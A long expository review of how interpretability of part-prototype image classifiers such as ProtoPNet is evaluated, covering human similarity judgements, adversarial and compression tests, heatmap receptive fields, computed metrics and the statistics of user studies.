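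In one experiment, 24 students compared ambiguous drawings with other figures. One drawing had three prongs and a bump that could be either a fourth prong or part of the base. Half of the students saw it beside a figure with three clear prongs, and the other half saw it beside one with four. The students listed what the two figures had in common and how they differed. Across 17 sets of such drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set fitted the neighbouring figure and 4.86 contradicted it. Even the differences they listed tended to fit it. For example, students who saw the drawing beside the four-pronged figure often wrote that the drawing's last prong was warped, so they had already counted the bump as a prong.

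With four sets of unambiguous drawings, the result reversed, and students mostly mentioned features that set the two figures apart. A small, blurred prototype may therefore look more like its match than a sharp one would, because viewers can read into it whatever the other picture shows. This would need a separate test, because the students listed features and did not rate similarity.

The respect in which two things seem similar also depends on who is looking. Medin and colleagues cite research in which physics novices grouped problems by their surface features and experts grouped them by the underlying principles. A radiologist and a crowd worker may likewise rate the similarity of two lung nodules differently, and both may be right about the property they judged.

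### What the network measures instead

A trained ProtoPNet scores a region against a prototype by the distance between their vectors. Unlike people's judgements, this score stays the same whichever of the two comes first and whatever else is on the screen.

Distances also have to be consistent with one another in a way that human similarity judgements don't. If two regions each lie at d² = 0.1 from a prototype, they can be at most d² = 0.4 from each other, because the distance can at most double and its square can at most quadruple. Tversky's counterexample is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia during the Cold War because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Similarly, two birds can each resemble a prototype, one in colour and the other in shape, without looking like each other.

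So there is no reason to expect ratings and scores to agree closely, which makes the correlation of 0.06 that HIVE found for ProtoTree less surprising than it first seems. But a weak correlation doesn't show what the network responds to. Two groups of researchers investigated this by altering the images and seeing how the scores changed.

#### Changing the score without changing the picture much

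Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does. They designed two experiments to break this rule, one using patches that only the network rates as similar and the other using patches that only a person does.

In the first, they took a correctly classified bird photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. A search algorithm then altered the pixels in small steps to lower the match score at the head and raise it elsewhere, such as on the stomach. It could change each colour value by no more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. In the examples they show, the altered photograph looks the same and the network still names the right species, but it now matches the head prototype to the stomach.

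They repeated this for 200 photographs with each of two networks and succeeded for 99.5% and 93.0% of them. But they counted a photograph as a success if any one of five attempts worked, one for each of its five highest-scoring prototypes. If the attempts were independent, success rates of about 65% and 41% per prototype would produce the same results. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced the success rates per photograph to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

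An attack like this shows that the score can fail to match how similar things look, but not how often this happens in ordinary photographs. In the second experiment, which is closer to practice, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset combined images from two sources. They then compared the scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The scores of the best-matching prototypes were sharply lower for the uncompressed versions, although the birds looked the same.

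Accuracy also fell, from between 80% and 82% to between 45% and 50%. These figures include the 100 species that were never compressed. Their test photographs were identical in both versions, so the whole loss must come from the other half, where accuracy fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use traces of compression to identify the species, while the explanations still showed heads and wings. When the researchers compressed training photographs of all species at random, the scores changed much less, but still somewhat.

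Hoffmann and colleagues call the noise imperceptible and the compression almost unrecognisable, but they didn't check this with participants. Someone who knew what to look for might notice the compression. Most people asked to rate similarity would be looking at the bird, though, and would probably give both versions similar ratings.

#### Hue, shape or texture

Researchers can change one property of an image at a time to find out what a match depends on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, by Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, does this for five properties. The method shifts the colours to change hue, warps the image along a wave to change shape, and smooths away fine detail to reduce texture. It also reduces contrast and saturation (the intensity of the colours).

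A property's importance is how much the similarity score drops, at the same place in the image, when that property is changed. Suppose a match scores 3.0. If the score falls to 1.2 when the hue changes and to 2.8 when the shape changes, hue has an importance of 1.8 and shape 0.2. To describe a prototype in general, the method averages these drops over all training images and gives more weight to images that match the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many images that don't contain the feature would pull every average towards zero.

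The results show how easily a viewer can misread a prototype. For one that shows webbed red feet, hue was by far the most important property, and the closest matches among other species had red feet without webbing, though a person might think that the webbing matters. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but its closest matches had dark eyes and shared the light and dark stripes around the eye. People see several prototypes of a white pelican as nearly identical, but one depends mostly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and two on hue.

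The scores are better for comparing prototypes with each other than for deciding which property the network relies on most. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues adjusted the five image changes so that each altered the network's internal representation by the same amount on average. If a network was very sensitive to hue, they would have changed the hue less.

They did not ask people which properties mattered, because they wanted to explain the network's behaviour, not human perception. That is reasonable for producing the scores, but they also conclude that the scores make the model's reasoning easier for users to reproduce, which only a user study could confirm.

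### What a low or a high rating can mean

A rating of "not similar" can have different causes. Suppose participants give that rating to a prototype with webbed red feet and a bird with red feet but no webbing. They may have attended to the webbing while the network responded to the colour. The match would then rest on a real feature of both birds, and telling participants about the colour might be enough to convince them. They would give the same rating if the network had matched a patch of wet sand, which would be a fault in the model. Or they may have noticed the red in both pictures but rated the pair lower because one bird was standing and the other swimming.

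Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking participants what the two pictures have in common and comparing the answers with importance scores. If people name shape but the match depends on hue, the explanation needs a clearer display. If they name hue and still see little resemblance, the match is probably poor.

High similarity ratings from people are harder to question because nothing seems wrong. Two sparrow heads look alike to almost anyone, even if the network gave them a high similarity score because both photographs were compressed.

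The altered images could help reveal such misunderstandings. Participants could be shown a match, then the same photograph with its hue changed, and asked to predict whether the similarity score will fall. Someone who has understood the red-feet prototype should expect a large drop when the hue changes and a small drop when the shape changes.

### Judging the wrong pixels

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the score often doesn't come from the highlighted patch, although this discussion has so far assumed that it does.

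The heatmap places each cell's score over the matching square of the photograph, but the cell's vector can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. In most networks used for part-prototype models, this area is the whole image on average, and the smallest average that Carmichael and colleagues found was about 70% of the image. A rectangle around a beak may therefore represent a score that also depended on the wings and the background.

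The position of each rectangle also assumes that a grid cell responds most to the area of the photograph beneath it. This is usually true in practice, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it. ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's highest score wherever it occurs in the grid, so swapping the grid's rows and columns would move the rectangles to other parts of the photograph without changing any score or decision.

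To measure the problem, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random noise and restored the pixels of the original photograph, beginning with those the heatmap marked as most important. They recorded how much of the photograph they had to restore before the similarity score returned to its original value. They did this for the usual heatmaps and for corrected ones based on the receptive fields:

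| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Average receptive field | Pixels needed, usual heatmap | Pixels needed, corrected heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 75.3% | 9.7% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.8% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 70.4% | 92.9% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50, shortened | 76.6% | 69.8% | 97.8% | 72.8% |

The usual rectangle is drawn around only the top 5% of the heatmap, far less than any value in the last two columns. The test may overstate the problem, because a photograph half-covered in noise is unlike anything the network was trained on, and the noise may keep the score down. But this limitation applies to both heatmaps, and the corrected one recovered the score with fewer pixels every time.

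Carmichael and colleagues propose PixPNet, a part-prototype network with limited receptive fields, so that a prototype can depend only on the area it shows. In the table, the network with the smallest receptive field is also the least accurate. They describe PixPNet as the only such model that truly locates parts of objects, but their most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100%, so an accurate display of one of its prototypes would show the entire photograph. They acknowledge that human studies are still needed.

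Researchers also choose the size of the rectangle. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes a rectangle around the top 10% of the heatmap instead of the top 5%. Descriptions of the method still tend to accept the heatmap without question. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), for example, describes it as highlighting the part of the image that most resembles the prototype.

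This makes the main studies harder to interpret. In the pairwise study, workers accepted at most 42.98% of any method's matches, but they judged only what lay inside the outlines. Some of the rejected matches may have been based on a good resemblance elsewhere in the photograph. In the experiment with the head and the stomach, the cell over the stomach may also draw on pixels from the head, so the network did not necessarily match a head with a stomach, though the rectangle would still mislead anyone who looked at it.

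### Asking a better question

The simplest remedy is to tell raters which property to compare. Researchers could ask how similar two patches are in colour, or the explanation could state that the match depends mostly on hue. Raters would then all judge the same property, ideally the one the network used. This works only if the property is named accurately. An explanation might label traces of image compression as texture, and a participant told to look for texture would examine the feathers. Naming a property may also make people more likely to find it, much as the students found a fourth prong.

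Researchers can also show participants three patches and ask which is the odd one out. Participants don't need a rating scale, and the model's answer follows from its distances. If d² is 0.5 between patches A and B, 2 between A and C, and 3 between B and C, the odd one out is C. Researchers can then count how often people and the model agree, which would be one time in three by chance.

The third patch supplies context that a single pair lacks, but changing it can change the answer, as Tversky's faces show. A red foot and a grey foot belong together when the third patch is a wing, but not when it is another red foot. Each pair should therefore appear with many different third patches. A study could cover all 120 sets of three that ten prototypes give, but ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes give about 1.3 billion, so researchers would have to sample.

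People may also judge patches differently when asked for the odd one out than when asked which two are most alike, although the answers should agree. Tversky found that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. For example, 67% of one group chose West and East Germany as more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as more different. A study could test whether wording has this effect with image patches by asking half of its participants each question.

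Odd-one-out questions measure agreement but don't explain anything to the viewer, whereas contrasting examples can. An explanation could show the red webbed feet next to red feet without webbing, which score highly, and grey webbed feet, which don't. ProtoConcepts shows several pictures that match a prototype, so viewers can see what is allowed to vary. Adding contrasting pictures would also let them see which changes break the match.

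The contrast should differ from the match in as few ways as possible. *Splitting the Differences* (Markman and Gentner, 1993) distinguishes differences that relate to what two things have in common from differences that don't. The difference between red feet and grey feet is of the first kind, because both are feet. Red feet and a tree trunk differ in so many unrelated ways that comparing them doesn't show what the network responds to. The altered images from the hue and shape tests would make good contrasts because each changes one property and little else.

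Contrasts can also show viewers that a score depends on something they can't see. If two photographs look the same but score very differently, as with the compressed birds, viewers learn that no visible difference explains the scores. They can also compare a photograph with a copy in which the highlighted patch is covered. If the score hardly changes, they learn that they have been looking at the wrong pixels.

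## Why ratings, test scores and computed metrics disagree

In three studies, people's accuracy using ProtoPNet's explanations ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. In the pairwise study by Davoodi and colleagues, workers correctly predicted 96% of the model's decisions. In HIVE, participants picked the right species out of four 54.5% of the time. When Ma and colleagues offered only two species, participants were right 51.5% of the time.

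To compare tests with different numbers of options, we have to allow for lucky guesses. The usual correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random:

share known = (share correct − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

Corrected for chance, the score is (54.5 − 25) / 75, or about 39%, on the four-choice test and (51.5 − 50) / 50, or 3%, on the two-choice test. The pairwise study has no fixed chance level, because the number of species on the screen depended on the image. If every screen showed at least two species, the corrected score is at least 92%.

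The gap between 39% and 3% may have little to do with how well people understood the explanations. Suppose participants can rule out two of four species because those birds look different, but can't tell the other two apart. They would score 50% in the four-choice test and also 50% in a two-choice test between the species they confuse. Ma and colleagues always offered the model's two leading candidates. Both scores are close to the published ones, but the correction would turn them into 33% and 0%. It misleads here because it assumes that people who don't know the answer guess among all the options, while these participants guess between only two of the four.

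### Counting numbers instead of comparing birds

The 96% needs a different explanation. Workers in the pairwise study saw ten prototypes, each with a species number and a relative confidence, and the instructions told them to look at these numbers when guessing the model's decision. An invented screen might contain the following:

| Species number | Relative confidence of its prototypes | Total |
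|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100%, 92%, 85%, 80%, 71% | 428% |
| 52 | 96%, 78%, 74% | 248% |
| 131 | 75%, 70% | 145% |

Anyone can tell that the answer is 14 without looking at the birds. Adding up the percentages is also very close to what ProtoPNet does. Each percentage is a similarity score divided by the highest score on the screen, so the species with the highest total of percentages also has the highest total of scores. The network's weights can change the result slightly. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten prototypes led to the model's original decision, so a worker could have scored close to 100% by adding the percentages without seeing any pictures.

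Two other results from the study fit this reading. Workers accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, so the pictures alone would probably not have led them to the right answer so often. Accuracy dropped to 49% with ProtoPool, where the screen left out many of the species that a prototype contributed to. Neither result proves that workers counted, and accuracy with ProtoPool may have dropped because its explanations are harder to follow in other ways too.

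ProtoPNet classifies an image by adding up scores, so participants can legitimately predict its output by doing the same. But this doesn't test whether the pictures mean something to them, which is what the case for prototypes depends on.

A control group that sees the species numbers and percentages without any images could show how much the pictures contribute. If this group also predicted about 96% of the decisions, the pictures would have added nothing to this task. A second group could see the usual screen with the pictures swapped at random between rows. People who use the pictures should notice that something is wrong and do worse, while people who count should do as well as they would with the usual screen. A third group could see the pictures and species numbers without the percentages, which would show how well people predict when they have to judge the strength of each match by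 eye.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe this as a general problem with prediction tasks. Many explanations contain the model's answer, so participants only have to read it there. For example, LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum, and its explanations include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal designed two tests that avoid the problem and used them on five methods, including one based on prototypes.

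Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with excerpts from film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative, and with records of individuals, which a model used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. They never saw explanations for the new inputs, so no explanation could reveal the model's output.

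In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They had to say what the model would predict for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered inputs. In both tests, Hase and Bansal balanced the original inputs so that the model was correct on half of them and participants couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer.

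The prototype method compares whole reviews or records, not parts of them. It scores each prototype as exp(−d²), where d² is the squared distance between the input and the prototype in the network's feature space. Each class gets the score of its most similar prototype, and the method predicts the class with the highest score. Because prototype scores aren't added together, the explanation needs only one prototype. Participants saw that prototype with the words or features that mattered most for the match.

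In one example, the model had classified a review as positive although it complained about the film, because it also mentioned a funny moment or two. The prototype was another lukewarm but positive review, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. The altered review replaced the complaint with a milder one but kept the funny moment and both marked words. This suggested that the prediction would stay the same, and it did.

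Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points (p = 0.032), from an average of about 63% without explanations. In the forward test, they lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could not look at while predicting.

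The evidence for a real difference between the two tests is weak. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 12-point gap has a p-value of about 0.06. All five methods also raised accuracy in the counterfactual test, by 2.5 to 9.5 points. Practice may account for part of the improvement, but everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so there was no control group to measure its effect.

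Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for the personal records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, but they note that this doesn't prove there is no connection. At the top of these ranges, accuracy would be about 20 points higher with explanations rated 6 than with those rated 2, which is a large difference.

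Their composite method, which combined the other four, shows the risk of relying on ratings. Participants rated it among the best for both kinds of data, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions for either. More information may make an explanation look more thorough without making it easier to use.

Researchers could adapt both tests to ProtoPNet. Participants could study photographs of a few species with the model's explanations, then predict its decisions for new photographs shown without explanations. In a counterfactual test, they could see the explanation for a photograph and predict whether the model would still choose the same species if the bird's throat were a different colour. Counting species numbers would not help participants in either test.

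### What people prefer, trust and recognise

Preferences depend on who is asked. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes an online survey in which students and research staff compared three methods, including ProtoPNet and ACE, the concept method from the pairwise study. Respondents who had used explanation methods before showed a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, while those without that experience preferred ACE. Yet crowd workers in the pairwise study chose ProtoPNet's prototypes over ACE's in 66% of comparisons, though few of them are likely to have used explanation methods before. The two studies presented the methods differently, which may be enough to reverse a preference. The 2026 paper concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are a poor way to evaluate explanations.

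An explanation can also increase trust without helping people decide when to trust. In a user study of six methods, *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that only confidence scores substantially helped people judge an AI decision. GradCAM's heatmaps were among the three methods that did best at making people trust a decision, but they gave no comparable help in judging it. The study didn't test prototypes. But confidence scores helped people without giving any reasons, so when a study shows numbers and pictures together, the numbers may be responsible for a benefit credited to the pictures.

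Preference and performance sometimes agree. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023), a review of how researchers evaluate these models, cites a large study by Jeyakumar and colleagues in which people preferred explanations by example for image classification. It also cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which AI experts performed much better with similar training images than with heatmaps. Both studies used whole images, so they don't show whether people would prefer, or do better with, the small patches that part-prototype networks use as explanations.

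Even performance can measure something other than understanding. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) compared ProtoPNet with two heatmap methods, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's confidence drops. LRP traces the model's output back through the network to the pixels. As a baseline, the researchers used maps from an online game in which people had marked the parts of an image that identify the object.

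Participants started with an almost black picture. Every four seconds, the website uncovered more of it, beginning with the pixels that the method ranked most important. Participants had one minute to type the object's name. The 102 images came from 17 familiar classes, such as airliners, horses and school buses. Seventy-six people registered and completed 3,836 rounds.

| Method | Objects recognised | Average number of pixels uncovered | Images for which it needed the fewest pixels |
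|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 14 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 16 |
| Maps made by people | 81% | 3,007 | 43 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 29 |

ProtoPNet ranks first in one column and last in another. It had an advantage in recognition because the website uncovered up to a sixth of the image for ProtoPNet but, in many cases, only about a tenth for the heatmap methods. On average, participants saw 40% more pixels with ProtoPNet than with LRP, so the 88% isn't evidence that its explanations were better.

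The participants also never saw a prototype. Dawoud and colleagues reduced ProtoPNet's explanation to a map of where the best-matching prototype responded, so that they could compare it with the heatmap methods. Because participants didn't compare one bird with another, the study tests only whether that map covers a recognisable part of the object.

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods give people nearly the same depth of understanding. The experiment doesn't support this, because participants named the object and did not have to say anything about the model. Someone who sees an eagle's beak will type "bald eagle" whether or not the model relied on the beak. A version that uncovered patches of the object in random order would have shown how much the rankings helped.

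In many images, ProtoPNet's maps had little or even slightly negative correlation with the maps made by people. Recognition therefore did not require the maps to agree with what people consider important, but several computed metrics measure this agreement.

### Two scores that need no participants

User studies take time and are hard to repeat exactly, so researchers often use metrics that a program can compute. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two such metrics for part-prototype networks in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They objected that HIVE gave subjective results and required too much human effort.

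Both scores use CUB's annotations, which mark the positions of 15 body parts. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, the program draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where the prototype responds most strongly, then lists the body parts inside the box.

A prototype is consistent if the same body part lies inside the box in at least 80% of these photographs. The consistency score is the share of a network's prototypes that are consistent. To measure stability, the program adds random noise to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The stability score is the share of photographs in which it does, averaged over all prototypes.

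Suppose a small network has three prototypes, each tested on ten photographs:

| Prototype | Most frequent part in the box | Same parts after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, 9 photographs | 8 photographs |
| 2 | Back, 8 photographs | 4 photographs |
| 3 | Wing, 7 photographs | 6 photographs |

The first two prototypes are consistent and the third is not, so the consistency score is 2/3, or 67%. Prototype 3 fails the consistency test even though it differs from prototype 2 by only one photograph. The stability score is the average of 80%, 40% and 60%, which is 60%.

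Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with five different underlying networks and found that between 15.1% and 31.6% of its prototypes were consistent. Their conclusion that most of the prototypes are not interpretable goes too far, because a prototype can have a clear meaning without belonging to one body part. For example, a prototype for yellow feathers might respond to the breast in one photograph and the wing in the next. Nauta and Seifert make the same point about all metrics based on annotated parts, which can miss a meaningful colour, texture or shape.

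The definition has other flaws. A prototype that finds the legs whenever they are visible still fails if three out of ten photographs don't show them. The box covers about a tenth of a typical input image, so a prototype that responds to the sky just above a bird's head could count as consistently marking the crown. A network whose ten prototypes for a species all mark the head could get a perfect consistency score, although nine of them would add little to the explanation.

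Huang and colleagues also modified ProtoPNet to raise its consistency and stability scores. With one underlying network, consistency rose from 15.1% to 70.6%, stability from 53.8% to 72.1% and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%. They see it as a strength of the scores that more accurate networks generally score higher. These results show that accuracy and consistency can improve together, but only a study with users could show whether the explanations became easier to understand.

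Other researchers have adopted the two scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses them to measure prototype quality, and *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, whose computer-generated birds have precisely annotated parts. *Tell me why* also adds a metric for how much of a prediction comes from the prototypes shown to the user. This metric would be low when the display leaves out most of the evidence, as a list of ten prototypes often does for ProtoPool.

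### Comparing the scores with human judgements

Huang and colleagues tested five of the methods that crowd workers judged in the pairwise study. The table shows the two scores, averaged over the five underlying networks, next to the share of prototypes and matches that workers found acceptable.

| Method | Consistency | Stability | Prototypes acceptable | Matches acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
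| TesNet | 54.8% | 63.4% | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.2% | 57.6% | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 16.9% | 23.6% | 89.6% | 35.0% |

TesNet ranks first in every column, but the order of the other methods varies. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency but the second most acceptable prototypes. Spearman's rank correlation of consistency with the acceptability of prototypes is 0, and with the acceptability of matches it is 0.5. With five methods, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant, so these values can't show whether the scores and people's judgements are related. The two studies also trained different networks, and the human results include cars and mammals as well as birds.

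The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Workers looked at one marked patch and decided whether it showed an identifying part of the subject, while the consistency score depends on where the prototype responds in many other photographs. A prototype can show a clear beak in its own training image and still respond to feet and tails elsewhere. People would notice this only in a test such as DisParQ's, where they have to find the prototype in a new image.

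ProtoTree may also score low because the metric suits the model poorly. The scores are computed as if each prototype belonged to a species, but ProtoTree's prototypes belong to forks in a tree, and the model often uses a prototype's absence to classify a photograph. An absent prototype still has a point of strongest response in the photograph, but its position means little and added noise can easily shift it.

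A different test of robustness ranks the two models in the opposite order. Nauta and Seifert report that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped and rotated test images, then checked which prototypes each model found. ProtoPNet found different prototypes, some of them from other classes, while ProtoTree followed the same path. This test measures which prototypes a model uses, whereas the stability score measures where it finds them. Researchers who call a model "stable" should say which they mean.

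The way researchers draw a prototype can change a metric even more. Nauta and Seifert report that 35% of ProtoTree's prototypes didn't overlap with the bird when Xu-Darme and colleagues drew them in the usual way, by enlarging the grid of similarity scores. When they traced the scores back to the pixels instead, the figure fell to 0.5%. Depending on the drawing method, the model could therefore seem to use the background often or almost never.

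Direct comparisons between computed metrics and people's answers mostly concern heatmaps. In HIVE, how well GradCAM's heatmaps covered the object was almost unrelated to participants' confidence and had no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. Nauta and Seifert cite this and two other studies as evidence that metrics based on annotations correlate poorly with what people do. The finding is a reason to distrust the consistency score, but it isn't conclusive, because that score measures whether a prototype returns to the same part of an object, not how well a heatmap covers the object.

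Researchers could test whether the consistency score predicts how well people recognize individual prototypes. They would record how often each prototype's most frequent body part falls inside the box, without applying the 80% threshold, and ask people to find the same prototypes in new photographs. About 85 prototypes would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and ProtoPNet has 2,000. If the correlation were high, researchers could use the score to discard poor models early and run human tests only on the promising ones.

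### Which properties still need human tests

Nauta and Seifert organise their review around twelve properties of a good explanation, called the Co-12. For seven of them, they recommend or describe tests with people:

| Property | What it covers | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation describes what the model computes | – |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Predicting the model's output |
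| Consistency | Whether the same input, or a retrained model, gives the same explanation | – |
| Continuity | Whether similar images get similar explanations | – |
| Contrastivity | Whether different decisions get different explanations | Guessing the class from its prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | How hard the prototypes are to understand | Judging whether patches belong together; finding an intruder |
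| Compactness | How long the explanation is | – |
| Composition | How the explanation is presented | Comparing formats with the same content |
| Confidence | Whether it includes reliable probabilities | – |
| Context | Whether it suits its users and their needs | Studies with real users and tasks |
| Coherence | Whether it fits what people already know | Rating satisfaction and plausibility |
| Controllability | Whether users can change it | Measuring the model after users correct it |

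The metrics' names can cause confusion. The consistency score of Huang and colleagues measures whether a prototype keeps to one body part, so it belongs under covariate complexity here. Their stability score belongs under continuity.

A dash means that a program can measure much of a property, not that the property is unimportant to people. But a good value for one property can hide a failure in another. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a classifier that detects whether an image contains a sun or a dog. It could use a single prototype that responds to both, which would be as compact as possible but would confuse anyone trying to work out what the prototype meant. Using two prototypes would make the explanation longer but clearer.

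*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this framework with 22 computed metrics, 13 of them new, for properties such as completeness, continuity and compactness. It compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on these metrics and describes PIP-Net as the most interpretable and robust of the three. But in the DisParQ study, people who saw PIP-Net's prototypes found the right region in a new image about 60% of the time, so a model can do well on computed metrics and still leave people unsure what its prototypes stand for.

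Human tests of the same property can disagree too. In an intruder test, participants look for the one patch in a group that doesn't match the same prototype as the others. Nauta and Seifert report that people found the intruder 97% to 99% of the time with concepts from ACE. In the pairwise study, workers accepted only 31% of ACE's pairs of patches as similar, the lowest share of any method.

The intruder test was probably too easy. If four patches show fur and the fifth shows a car tyre, people can spot the tyre even if the fur patches don't look much alike. Nauta and Seifert suggest choosing intruders that somewhat resemble the prototype, or including patches that match it less closely. If the fifth patch showed feathers, participants would have to know whether the prototype stands for fur or for anything soft and brown.

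## Participants, samples and statistics

Even a well-designed question produces a different percentage each time researchers ask new people about new images. How much the result varies depends on how many people and images the study includes and how carefully people answer. Online studies now have another source of error, because some answers come from language models.

### How many people a comparison needs

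Suppose two groups see different explanations and researchers compare their average accuracy. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation between people, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With an SD of 30 points and a difference of 10 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 100, or about 141 people per group.

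A standard deviation of 30 points is realistic. In the agreement task in "HIVE", it was 36 points for ProtoPNet's incorrect predictions and 16 to 33 points for the heatmap methods, according to the paper's supplementary material.

Most of the studies described here had about 50 people per group or fewer. With 50 per group, a study has about a 38% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The difference would have to be about 17 points for that chance to reach 80%. Small studies also overestimate the differences they detect. At this size, an observed difference has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant, so every study that detects the true 10-point difference overestimates it, and the average estimate among those studies would be 16 points.

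A study can gain power by asking each person more questions as well as by recruiting more people, because part of the SD is luck on a short test. HIVE's participants judged only five incorrect predictions each, and five guesses at even odds give an SD of 22 points even if everyone is equally able. If the total SD is 30, the real differences between people have an SD of about 20, because variances add. With 20 questions instead of five, the total SD would fall to 23 and the required number of participants to about 82 per group.

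Researchers can also have each person judge both methods, which removes general differences in ability from the comparison. Under the same assumptions, about 80 people in total, each answering five questions per method, would be enough instead of 282. Researchers then have to vary the order of the methods between participants, or practice will favour whichever comes second.

### Images are a sample too

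HIVE used ten sets of images with five people per set. If one set happens to contain several misleading photographs, all five people who see it will do worse, so their scores are not five independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sets. With m people per set, the uncertainty of the average corresponds to a smaller sample:

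effective number = number of people / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. For m = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, it is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so 50 people count as about 28. Other arrangements give very different results with the same ρ:

| Image sets | People per set | People in total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
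| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 125 |

With ten sets, the effective number can't exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50, however many people take part. Giving each of 50 people a different set would be the most efficient use of them, but researchers couldn't then tell whether a low score came from a difficult set or a weak participant.

This correction can change a conclusion. HIVE's participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's incorrect predictions and 67.2% of GradCAM's. If all 50 people in each study count as independent, the standard error of the 13.6-point difference is 6.1 points and p is about 0.03. With a design effect of 1.8, the standard error rises to 8.2 points and p to about 0.10. People in both studies leaned towards believing the model, and this finding is more robust for GradCAM, whose 67.2% would still be almost four standard errors above 50% with the correction.

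#### Models with two kinds of chance

A mixed-effects model handles people and images together. For answers that are either right or wrong, a simple version is

log odds of a correct answer = baseline + method + person + image

Log odds are 0 when the chance of being right is 50% and positive when it is higher. Suppose the baseline is 0, the new method adds 0.4, an able participant adds 0.5 and a difficult photograph subtracts 0.8. This participant then has a 43% chance of being right about this photograph without the new method and a 52% chance with it.

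The model treats both the participants and the images as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. Its result therefore applies to new participants viewing new images. Averaging each person's score and then comparing the groups gives a result that applies only to new participants viewing the same images.

A method may also help more with some photographs than with others. In the ProtoConcepts study, both groups saw explanations for the same ten photographs, so a photograph that was difficult for everyone affected both averages. But if the benefit of showing several pictures varied between photographs with an SD of 15 points (a value chosen for illustration), using ten photographs would contribute a standard error of 15 / √10 = 4.7 points. Combined with the 3.8 points from the participants, the standard error would be 6.1 points, and the two-sided p-value for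 the 10.6-point difference would rise from about 0.005 to about 0.08 (the published 0.003 fits a one-sided test). With 40 photographs, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.02.

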